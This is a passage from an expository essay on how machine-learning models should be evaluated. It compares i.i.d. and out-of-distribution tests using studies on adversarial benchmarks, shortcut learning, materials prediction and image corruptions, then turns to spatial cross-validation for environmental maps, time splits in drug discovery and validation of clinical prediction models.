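Another precaution is to train several copies of the controller from different seeds and try each on the real robot. If they score the same in simulation but differ in reality, the engineer can't use the simulator to choose which one to install. If they all do equally well in reality, that is somewhat reassuring, though copies trained in one simulator can share a flaw that only some other part of the factory would expose. Even 100 real grasps per copy can be useful. A copy that succeeds in 90 of them has a margin of error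 of about six points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from a copy that succeeds in 70, but not from one that succeeds in 85.

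## Arguments against o.o.d. tests as the default

Most of the failures in the last section were found only because someone tested a model on shifted data, which supports the proposal by Geirhos and colleagues to make such tests the default. But o.o.d. tests have problems of their own. People may choose test items because models fail on them, or choose a shift that has little to do with the failures they care about or that is hardly a shift for the model being tested. Sometimes the i.i.d. score would have ranked the models in the same order.

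### Test sets made of failures

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that standard language benchmarks were in a bad state, because the best systems had overtaken human scores on popular benchmarks but still failed simple tests of the same skills. However, Bowman and Dahl object to a popular remedy called adversarial filtering, which keeps only the candidate questions that one or more existing models get wrong. In one version, people write the questions and try to fool a model.

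Choosing test examples that current models get wrong guarantees low scores, at least for a while, but Bowman and Dahl deny that it guarantees a useful test. They note in a footnote that one could build a benchmark entirely from the errors of any imperfect model. A model with 99.9% accuracy would score zero on a benchmark built from its own errors.

Bowman and Dahl also argue that filtering rewards models for being different instead of better. Suppose model A gets 1,000 of 10,000 questions wrong, and those 1,000 become the test. Model B also gets 1,000 wrong, but shares only 100 of these errors with A. Model C makes half of A's errors and no others. On the filtered test, B scores 90% and C scores 50%, although C makes half as many errors as B on the full set. The test leaves out the other 900 questions that B gets wrong, because A gets them right. Bowman and Dahl worry that developers could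 exploit this by avoiding the data used to train A, so that their model makes different mistakes.

Filtering can also remove whole topics. If model A handles negation well, few questions about negation remain, and the test won't show when a later model handles it badly.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested some of these claims in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Bowman is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. The team filtered the validation sets of four English-language datasets with each of 18 models, then scored all 18 models on each filtered set. The filtering program uses the chosen model, called the adversary, to turn every question into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, deletes the questions that enough classifiers get right, and repeats this until few more questions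 drop out.

In MNLI, one of the datasets, models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of adversary.

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few correct answers can move a model several places, as Phang and colleagues point out. But when models took a test filtered with their own base model, nearly all of them fell several places and none rose. Noise alone would also have moved some of the weaker models up.

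Stronger adversaries also left a larger share of questions that human annotators had disagreed on. A low score on such questions may mean only that a model sided with the minority. Phang and colleagues suggest that models could instead predict how human answers are distributed. They still consider adversarial test sets viable, as long as researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score.

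These results bear on the three conditions that Geirhos and colleagues set for a good o.o.d. test. The test must have a clear shift, it must have a well-defined intended solution, and most current models must struggle with it. The second condition rules out asking a model trained on photographs to classify white noise. They give the third condition because most conceivable shifts are uninteresting and researchers have limited time.

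That condition is a form of selection for difficulty, but how much harm it does depends on what researchers select. Geirhos and colleagues list ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that several leading models consistently misclassify, as an encouraging example. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies to it directly. Their list also includes ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to standard test images. Nobody chose the individual images because a model had failed on them, so a model gains no advantage from making different mistakes from some adversary. A defender of o.o.d. tests can therefore accept the objection, choose a difficult shift, and draw the items at random from the shifted distribution. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but keeping only the shifts that cause trouble still makes models in general look more fragile than they are.

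Filtering for hard questions doesn't have to distort the score either. A tester can also score a random sample of the questions that the filter removed and take a weighted average of the two error rates, as with the photographs taken at dusk.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair i.i.d. benchmarks. They set four criteria: a good score should imply robust performance on the task within its domain, the labels should be reliable, the test should be able to detect differences that matter, and it should discourage harmful social biases. The third criterion becomes expensive to meet as accuracy rises. A few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. On optimistic assumptions, they estimate that 500,000 questions with ten human labels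 each would cost over a million dollars. A program that generates questions and their answers avoids nearly all of that cost.

The first criterion is harder to satisfy, because a system must not be able to approach human scores without using the intended skills. Random sampling does nothing to ensure this. Bowman and Dahl know that current benchmarks fall short because other researchers wrote simple test cases outside those benchmarks and found that high-scoring systems failed them. Those test cases were o.o.d. tests, so Bowman and Dahl's programme needs such tests to find the flaws in the benchmark, even if the headline score is i.i.d. They also see a place for occasional adversarial competitions that compare how hard it is to find each system's failures. Every system in such a competition faces questions aimed at it, so none has the advantage that B had over C.

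### One shift out of many

A method's score on one shift may be a poor guide to its score on another. Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of reinforcement learning methods changed from shift to shift. Yu and colleagues report that no training method has yet brought large improvements across all kinds of shift, and that most image datasets for o.o.d. testing cover only one kind.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined a common use of these tests in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* They studied ten models, all trained on the SQuAD dataset, that answer questions by picking words out of a passage. Researchers had already documented several shortcuts in such models, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question, or choosing the first name of a suitable type (for example, the first person mentioned when the question begins with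 "who").

To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut answers correctly and those it doesn't, and calculated how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group. They ranked the models by their average drop in accuracy over five shortcuts and used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare this ranking with the ones from six accuracy tests. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

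| Accuracy test | Agreement with the shortcut ranking ($\tau$) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (i.i.d.) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA.) With only ten models, $\tau$ has a standard deviation of about 0.25 for unrelated rankings. The results for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are therefore what one might expect from tests unrelated to these shortcuts. The top three's small lead over the i.i.d. test could also be chance.

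The i.i.d. test had an advantage, because the shortcut measure uses the same SQuAD questions. A model that gets nearly all of them right has little room for a large accuracy gap between questions where shortcuts work and questions where they don't. Even so, the results are evidence against treating a score on some other dataset as a measure of robustness. The model that came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions lost 4.65% of its accuracy on average when shortcuts didn't work. The model that relied least on shortcuts lost 3.61%, and it had tied for the best i.i.d. score.

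One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts, which an o.o.d. test then can't reveal. Štefánik and colleagues trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the shortcuts in SQuAD. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA lost about 15% and 16% of their accuracy when the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3% for the one trained on SQuAD. But this can't be the whole explanation, since TriviaQA was also the best test for revealing shortcuts. The researchers suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions worked badly as tests because of their unusual formatting, so they may be testing how well a model copes with the format.

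The study covers one task and a handful of known shortcuts, but the best model has also depended on the shift in experiments in other fields. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024), a graph neural network was the best at predicting properties of compounds with certain metals when the training data lacked only one metal at a time, but simpler models based on decision trees did better on the same metals when the data lacked a whole column of the periodic table.

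Defenders of o.o.d. tests can reply that a shift need not be arbitrary. A hospital that plans to buy a new scanner knows which shift it faces. They can also point out that three of the five o.o.d. tests of the question-answering models tracked shortcuts at least as well as the i.i.d. test did. Yu and colleagues recommend using such tests to find out where a model works and where it doesn't, and they favour datasets that vary several attributes. This is a good use of the tests, but it gives a list of results for named shifts, not a single "o.o.d. score" that could replace the i.i.d. score as a default.

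### Tests inside the training range

A shift that is clear to a test's designers sometimes makes little difference to the model. Li, Rubungo and colleagues looked for such cases among models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. They used three databases of calculated values, each covering between 76,000 and a million materials. For each task, they removed from the training data every material with a certain element, an element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or a certain crystal symmetry, then tested the models on those materials. There were over 700 tasks, chosen by rule and not for their difficulty.

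An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average of the test set. In each task on one database, one element was missing from the training data, so the models had no examples of how it bonds with anything. The graph network still scored above 0.95 in 85% of these tasks, and a simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%.

They could do this because they describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. Magnesium is similar in these properties to elements in the training data. The researchers mapped the graph network's internal representation of each material and found that 76% of the magnesium compounds lay in regions well covered by the training data. For oxygen, 87% of the compounds lay outside these regions, and $R^2$ for those compounds was close to zero.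 The few oxygen compounds inside had an $R^2$ above 0.9.

When a network trained on simpler crystals was tested on crystals with five or more elements, 92% of the test crystals lay inside the training range, and the network's error on them was lower than on the i.i.d. test. This counts against earlier work that had presented success on such crystals as an emergent ability of deep networks.

What counts as "inside" depends on the model, because the researchers drew the map from each model's own representation or input features. A language model that processes the name of each element as a separate word did worst in most of the tasks with a missing element, despite good i.i.d. scores. The researchers suspect that it had no information about the missing element's resemblance to others. The same test can therefore be easy interpolation for one model and extrapolation for another. All 700 tasks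 are still o.o.d. by the usual definition, but a good score on them isn't evidence that a model can go beyond what it has learned.

An o.o.d. test can also stop being out-of-distribution when the training data grow. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues praised ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted images. Models then usually learned from curated photographs without such corruptions, but many later models learned from web collections like LAION, which contains hundreds of millions of images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, including Geirhos, 2025) reports that images resembling those in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model saw similar corruptions in training.

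They designed six stranger distortions to replace the old ones. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of other small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, the new images are about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from it.

As further evidence, Li, Klein and colleagues point out that models find the new images harder. This is weaker evidence, because images can be hard without being unfamiliar. For example, a sticker may hide the object. The researchers also set the strongest distortions so that either people or a standard network could only guess, which means low scores are partly a result of the design. To test how much unfamiliarity contributed, they trained one model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67%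 on images with stickers, so much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity.

The new test shows that the more data a model is trained on, the stranger an image must be to count as o.o.d., and the less it resembles anything that people will ask the model to classify. Li, Klein and colleagues accept that their distortions are highly artificial and defend them as a stand-in for unexpected inputs in general. This is plausible, but the choice of distortions is still arbitrary, since a model that classifies mosaics well may do badly on other unexpected inputs. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers on these images.

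Mislabelled tests are a good reason to compare a test with the training data before drawing conclusions about generalization, but not to discard the scores. If people upload blurred photographs to an app, the developer needs to know how well the model handles blur, whether or not the training data included it.

### When the i.i.d. score gives the same ranking

The last argument is that o.o.d. tests often add little. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy in experiments with more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to the large networks of the time. They plotted each model's two accuracies against each other on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it spreads out differences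 near the top. On this scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. Here $R^2$ measures how well the line fits:

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | New images collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Different lighting and textures | 0.975 |
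| Animal photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added random noise | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines can arise. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the inputs of each are normally distributed around $y\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$, scaled to length 1, is right with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Now suppose the shift moves the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

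$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{o.o.d. accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{i.i.d. accuracy}) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

The first term is a straight line through the origin, the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but its typical size is only $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d})$, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% i.i.d. accuracy falls to about 87% and one with 80% falls to about 72%, so their order stays the same.

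The derivation assumes that the shift does not depend on the models. An adversary who knows a classifier can point $\Delta$ directly against $\theta$, which makes the last term about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger, or 100 times in 10,000 dimensions. Miller and colleagues note that this can break the linear trend between i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy. This is another reason not to generalize from test sets built from examples that models get wrong.

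Even if the line fits perfectly, some purposes still require o.o.d. tests. Predicting a model's accuracy after a shift requires the slope and position of the line, and finding these takes o.o.d. tests of at least a few models. A close fit across thousands of very different models can also hide differences between similar ones. If the o.o.d. accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the probit scale and $R^2$ is 0.99, models still scatter around the line by about 0.08, or 3 percentage points near an accuracy of 50%. This scatter is large enough for copies of one network to differ considerably under a shift, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 did.

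For some shifts, i.i.d. and o.o.d. accuracy have no linear relationship. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% i.i.d. accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new images.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the same tumour dataset. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions with higher i.i.d. accuracy tended to do worse on data from the new hospital, which counts even more against the redundancy argument. The differences in i.i.d. accuracy were small, but the pattern became much clearer when the researchers added classifiers trained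 with a method that pushed them to rely on different features. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the pattern disappeared. They argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five further datasets. One of them, waterbirds, is partly artificial, because its makers altered the backgrounds of bird photographs. To see how backgrounds can produce such a pattern, suppose the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training photographs, and a rule based on the bird itself is right 90% of the time. A rule based on the background is then five points more accurate on the i.i.d. test. If the backgrounds match in only 5% of the new photographs, it is 85 points less accurate on those. A developer who expects such photographs but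 selects models by i.i.d. accuracy will choose the wrong one.

The materials study suggests when models are likely to keep their i.i.d. ranking on o.o.d. tests. On new crystal symmetries, where the models predicted well in most tasks, they ranked much as they did on i.i.d. tests. On compounds of hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, the hardest elements, the model with the worst i.i.d. error on that database came first or second. When Li, Rubungo and colleagues increased the training set from 10,000 materials to a million, the graph network's i.i.d. error kept falling, but its error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold.

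The question-answering models show a similar contrast. In the scores that Štefánik and colleagues published, the i.i.d. test put 39 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as TriviaQA did, but only 25 in the same order as NaturalQuestions. No one could have told from the i.i.d. scores alone which of the two o.o.d. tests was redundant.

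## Maps, drug candidates and patients: fields that compared both kinds of test

In most of the experiments in the last section, researchers could compare i.i.d. and o.o.d. scores, but they couldn't check which was closer to the model's performance on the population they cared about. Researchers who make environmental maps can check this by treating a finished map as the truth. They train a model on a small sample of the map's cells, calculate its error over the whole map, and see which kind of test predicts that error using only the sample.

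Such maps show quantities that people can measure only at scattered places, such as the carbon in the soil or the weight of the trees in a forest. A model learns to predict the quantity from data available everywhere, such as rainfall, altitude and satellite images, and then fills in the rest of the map. The target population is every cell of the map, counted equally.

### Random and spatial cross-validation

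Field measurements are expensive, so mapmakers often use cross-validation instead of setting some aside purely for testing. In the ten-fold version, they divide the measurements into ten groups, called folds, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth. They repeat this until every fold has been the test set once, then combine the errors. They make the final map with a model trained on all the data.

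Random cross-validation assigns measurements to folds at random. The usual condition for this to work, stated in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), is that the data are i.i.d., so that held-out data can play the role of new data. Environmental measurements rarely meet this condition. They often come in clusters because people collect them near roads, in research forests or wherever a logging company has made an inventory. Places near each other also tend to be alike, which geographers call spatial autocorrelation.

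Spatial cross-validation keeps the test places away from the training places. One version divides the region into blocks or clusters and holds out one block or cluster at a time. Another, buffered leave-one-out cross-validation, tests the model on one place at a time and removes all training data within a chosen distance of it. Both are a kind of o.o.d. test, because the model has to predict for an area where it has no training data.

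### The case for spatial tests

Two widely used maps of tropical forest carbon had good test scores but showed opposite patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, blamed the tests. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries to estimate forest biomass in cells one kilometre across. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the biomass from 36 satellite and environmental variables.

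In random ten-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass ($R^2$) was 0.53, and the root mean squared error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. The researchers then sorted the cells into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. $R^2$ fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. A model that used none of the 36 variables and always predicted the average of its training data had an error of 82 tonnes per hectare.

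In buffered cross-validation, $R^2$ fell from 0.50 with no buffer to about 0.15 when the nearest training cell was 50 km away, and to practically zero beyond 100 km.

To find out what the model had learned, Ploton and colleagues trained a second model on only each cell's coordinates, and it predicted biomass about as well. They could also predict a cell's location from the 36 variables with an error of about 25 km. The original model had therefore probably learned to recognise where a cell was and to predict something close to the biomass of its neighbours. This is a shortcut, much like the sea-floor classifier's use of latitude. Ploton and colleagues found something similar in a published global map of nematode worms, where the model had an $R^2$ of 0.86 in random cross-validation and one that used only coordinates reached 0.80.

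These comparisons are strong evidence that the satellite and environmental variables contain little information about biomass in dense forest beyond identifying the location. But a map can be accurate even if its model uses this shortcut. If a cell is two kilometres from a measured plot, the plot's biomass is a good guide to the cell's, and it makes sense for the model to use it. The score that describes the whole map therefore depends on what share of its cells are close to a plot.

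Ploton and colleagues came close to working this out. They used the curve from the buffered test to convert each cell's distance from the nearest plot into an expected $R^2$, and mapped the results. But they went further in their conclusion, where they called random cross-validation "inherently invalid" for spatial data and wanted spatially explicit tests to become the norm for all large-scale ecological maps.

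### The Amazon experiment

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) tested that conclusion in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, using a biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin, or about 1.5 million cells of one square kilometre. They took the data from one of the two tropical maps that Ploton and colleagues had questioned. That map's accuracy didn't matter, because the experiment only needed a "truth" with a realistic spatial pattern.

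The researchers trained a random forest on 28 environmental variables from 500 cells and calculated its true error over the whole area. They estimated that error in four ways: by random cross-validation, by spatial cross-validation with held-out clusters, by buffered cross-validation with a radius of 350 km, and from a fresh random sample of 500 cells. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training cells: a regular grid with a random starting point, a simple random sample, and a clustered sample.

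The fresh random sample gave unbiased estimates for all three designs, and these varied little between repetitions. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and random designs, but too optimistic for the clustered design. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic for every design, and the buffered test was severely pessimistic.

A rough calculation explains most of this. If $n$ points lie at random in an area $A$, the average distance from any place to the nearest point is about

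$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}},$$

which is 28 km for 500 cells in the Amazon area. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 450 cells, and the distance grows only to 29 km. The random test is therefore almost exactly as hard as the real task. In the buffered test, the nearest training cell is at least 350 km away, over twelve times as far as for a typical cell of the map. When the training cells come in clusters, on the other hand, a held-out cell usually has a training cell close by, while most of the map does not.

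The sizes of these errors may not carry over to real forests. The "true" map was itself made using satellite data, and the random forest's inputs included similar data, so the inputs probably had a real relationship to the mapped biomass. In Ploton and colleagues' field data, the inputs apparently had almost no relationship to biomass. The direction of the errors is more trustworthy because it follows from the distances.

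### Why nearby test points do no harm

Ploton and colleagues argued that a test cell within about 100 km of a training cell isn't independent of it and so can't serve as a new observation. Wadoux and colleagues replied that this confuses two kinds of independence.

A finished map is a finite population of cells, like the rangers' photo archive, so a random sample of cells gives an unbiased estimate of its average squared error, however close together the cells are. The draws are independent because picking one cell has no effect on which cell is picked next, even if the two are neighbours or one lies beside a training plot. Spatial cross-validation is meant to ensure that the biomass in one place is no guide to the biomass in another, but the guarantee for random samples doesn't require that.

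Cells near training plots are usually easier to predict. They are also part of the map, and a random draw includes them in the right proportion. Suppose that the root mean squared error is 20 tonnes per hectare in cells near a plot and 40 tonnes elsewhere. If 90% of the cells are near a plot, the error for the whole map is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 20^2 + 0.1 \times 40^2} \approx 23 \text{ tonnes},$$

and a test that excludes nearby cells gives 40. If only 10% are near a plot, the error for the whole map is 38 tonnes, and a test that includes only nearby cells gives 20. Random cross-validation makes this second mistake when the plots are clustered, because it draws from the list of plots instead of the list of cells.

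This is consistent with the sea-floor readings, where a random split was badly misleading because the model was meant for future cruises, on which no reading would have labelled neighbours. A map, by contrast, includes the places next to its training plots.

In a probability sample, according to Wadoux and colleagues, every cell must have some chance of selection, and the tester must know that chance for each selected cell. The chances can differ between cells, because the tester can weight the results to account for them. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to making maps from satellite data, describes stratified random sampling as a widely recommended general-purpose design. The tester divides the map into parts, such as one for each type of land cover, and draws a random sample from each, so that rare types get enough test cells.

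*Loss of tropical moist broadleaf forest has turned Africa's forests from a carbon sink into a source* compares its biomass map with airborne laser measurements and reports an $R^2$ of 0.85, but cautions that this may be too optimistic because the measured places are close to the training data. By Wadoux and colleagues' argument, this closeness is a reason to distrust the figure only if the measured places are closer to the training data than a typical map cell is.

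### Samples that come in clusters

All sides in this dispute would prefer a fresh random sample, but mapmakers often can't get one. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* describes the usual difficulties. Large maps have to rely on data that others gathered for other purposes. National forest inventories would help, but their methods differ between countries, and most of their data has restricted access. Mapmakers therefore need to know which form of cross-validation is the best substitute.

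In the Amazon experiment, random cross-validation overestimated accuracy when the training cells were clustered. Some later studies have nevertheless cited Wadoux and colleagues to justify using it instead of spatial cross-validation. That is reasonable only if the data are spread fairly evenly.

The same group and one more colleague studied clustered data more closely in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). They treated maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth and tried five layouts of about 5,000 training points each, with 100 repetitions. One layout used the pattern of Ploton and colleagues' central African plots, enlarged to fit western Europe. Besides the usual methods, they tested a weighted version of random cross-validation that gives errors more weight in thinly sampled areas than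 in densely sampled ones.

| Layout of training points | Random | Weighted | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | Close | Close | Too pessimistic |
| Regular grid | Close | Close | Too pessimistic |
| Moderately clustered | Too optimistic | Closest of the three | Too pessimistic |
| Strongly clustered | Too optimistic | Better, but still too optimistic | Too pessimistic |
| Central African pattern, with large gaps | Much too optimistic | Much too optimistic | Closest, but still biased |

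The last row partly supports Ploton and colleagues, since spatial cross-validation came closest to the map's true accuracy when plots were laid out like theirs. De Bruin and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed, because a region without data may be easier or harder to predict than the blocks the test holds out. Nobody can tell in advance how large the blocks should be to make up for the difference. De Bruin and colleagues recommend random cross-validation for evenly spread samples, the weighted version for moderately clustered ones, and more fieldwork or a smaller map if there are large gaps.

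### Matching the test to the map

Random and spatial cross-validation both set the distance between test and training places without regard to the map. In 2022, Milà and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour distance matching, which chooses this distance to match the task. The method held out one place at a time, which made it very slow for large datasets. *kNNDM CV* (Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to work with folds, which cut the time for 4,000 strongly clustered training points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

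The method compares two curves. Let $G_{\text{map}}(r)$ be the share of the map's cells that have a training place within distance $r$, and $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ the share of test places that have one within $r$ during cross-validation. The mismatch is the area between the curves,

$$W = \int_0^{\infty} \left|G_{\text{test}}(r) - G_{\text{map}}(r)\right| dr,$$

known as the Wasserstein distance. It is a number of kilometres. If every test place has a training place 5 km away, but every cell of the map is 30 km from the nearest one, $W$ is 25 km.

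The program first checks whether the training places are closer to one another than the map's cells are to them. If it finds no sign of this, it uses ordinary random folds. Otherwise it groups the training places into clusters, merges the clusters into folds and calculates $W$. Fewer, larger clusters put longer distances between folds, so the program tries many numbers of clusters and keeps the folds with the smallest $W$.

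Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues tested this on an artificial environmental variable in Spain and Portugal, with 100 training places in five layouts. The estimates were reasonably accurate for all five, although they varied more when the clustering was strong. Across many possible sets of folds, estimates were less accurate when $W$ was larger, and $W$ accounted for 60% to 73% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the measure of error. This is useful because a mapmaker can calculate $W$ without knowing the truth.

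In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) returned to the Amazon map. They argue that most real maps lie between interpolation, where the training data cover the whole area, and extrapolation, where the data cover none of it. They measure a map's position on this scale with another Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances between training places with the distances from the map's cells to the training places. The value is small for a random sample, larger for clustered training places, and largest when the training data come from a separate region.

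They repeated the experiment 100 times with each of four layouts: random, with some areas missing, clustered, and entirely outside the area to be mapped. Random cross-validation was suitable for the random layout but often too optimistic for the rest. Spatial cross-validation tested the model farther from its training data than the map required, except when the data came from a separate region. The matched folds gave reliable estimates for every layout except the separate region, where all forms of cross-validation were too optimistic.

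Two of the three researchers helped to develop the matching method, so independent tests of it would be welcome. They agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample of the map gives an unbiased estimate and that every form of cross-validation, including theirs, is a proxy. The two groups disagree about what to do without such a sample. The matching method addresses the earlier objection that spatial tests force a model to extrapolate, because matched folds require extrapolation only to the extent that the map does.

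### Where the score applies

Dividing the data differently doesn't help when the map includes conditions that the data lack. If all the plots are in lowland forest and the map includes mountains, no set of folds will test the model on a mountain. Matching the distances makes the test harder, but the test may still be much easier than the real task.

Meyer and Pebesma suggested in 2021 that mapmakers should instead claim accuracy only for the cells that resemble the training data. Their method measures how far each cell's inputs, such as rainfall and altitude, are from those in the training data. It sets a limit by measuring the same kind of distance between the test and training places during cross-validation. The cross-validation score should roughly hold for cells within the limit, called the "area of applicability", but the method gives no accuracy estimate for the rest.

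In the 2026 experiment, the cross-validation scores were closer to the true error when Linnenbrink and colleagues considered only the cells in this area. The area also depends on the test. Random folds resemble each other closely, so they give a low limit and a small area. A mapmaker who uses them on clustered data can report high accuracy, but only for a small part of the map.

The area of applicability checks only the inputs, so it can miss a change in how they relate to the quantity on the map. Two regions may have the same rainfall and altitude but different soils. If the model has no information about soil, neither it nor the check will distinguish the two regions. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn that predictions for a distant region are risky even when its inputs resemble the training data.

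### When the usual tests are too pessimistic

A sample can differ from a map in ways other than distance. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) examined a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. (Wadoux and colleagues criticised Brenning's earlier work on spatial cross-validation, among other studies.) The data came from 503 monitoring stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, where the variance of a simple model's errors was three times as high as in the countryside.

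Random and spatial cross-validation both test the model mostly where the stations are. Brenning and Suesse therefore weighted the errors so that the test locations matched the whole country in their surroundings and their distance from other stations. Their error estimates were typically 15% to 35% lower than those from other methods.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. With the average squared error in the countryside scaled to 1, the average in the cities is 3. If half the test places are urban, the test average is 2. If 2% of the country is urban, the map average is 1.04. The map's root mean squared error is then $\sqrt{1.04/2} = 0.72$ times the test's, or 28% lower.

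Nobody knows the true pollution in every part of Germany, so the lower figure is plausible but unconfirmed. Brenning and Suesse got better evidence from simulations, where they knew the truth. When the sample favoured one end of an environmental gradient, matching only the distances left a bias. Weighting by both distance and environment nearly removed it, if the test places covered the full range of conditions on the map.

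This is the same kind of correction as reweighting the photographs taken at dusk. Because a few rural stations have to represent most of the country, the estimate from all 503 stations was only about as precise as one from 63 equally weighted stations.

### Drug candidates

Chemists who develop drugs face a similar choice when they train models to predict from a molecule's structure how strongly it will act on a given protein. They tend to make molecules in families, with small changes from one to the next, so a random split usually leaves close relatives of each test molecule in the training data. A leave-class-out split holds out whole families, much as spatial cross-validation holds out whole regions. But in practice the model has to predict the activity of the molecules chemists will make next, some from known families and some from new ones.

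Robert Sheridan's *Time-split cross-validation as a method for estimating the goodness of prospective prediction* (2013) compared these two splits with one based on time. *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective* (2020) describes the method as dividing the data at a single date into training and test sets. Sheridan found that random splits were too optimistic about predictions for later molecules and leave-class-out splits too pessimistic, while the time split came closest. As with the clustered samples in the Amazon, the best test was the one that resembled the task, which required some distribution shift, but less than the leave-class-out split imposed.

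A time split uses only one past period to represent the future, and it can't show how the model will change what chemists do. If chemists make only the molecules that the model predicts will be highly active, the new molecules will differ from those of earlier years. *Pursuing a Prospective Perspective* therefore distinguishes time splits from "prospective validation", which simulates the model's intended use, including its effects on the data people collect later.

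### Patients

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of a stroke in the next ten years. Researchers can test these models on patients from the same source as the training data (internal validation) or on patients from elsewhere (external validation). They often consider external validation the stronger evidence.

*Targeted validation* (Sperrin et al., 2022) argues that medical models should be tested on data representative of the population and setting where doctors will use them. If the training data also came from that population and setting, a careful internal validation can be enough, without validation elsewhere.

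Suppose a hospital develops a model for its own emergency department, and the model gives a certain group of patients a 10% risk of readmission. If 10% of such patients return, the model is right about them on average. In another country, only 5% of similar patients might return, because family doctors there provide more care after discharge. An external validation there would show that the model overestimates the risk, but this would be no reason for the first hospital to stop using it. A hospital in the second country that was considering the model would need that result, because its own patients would be the target population.

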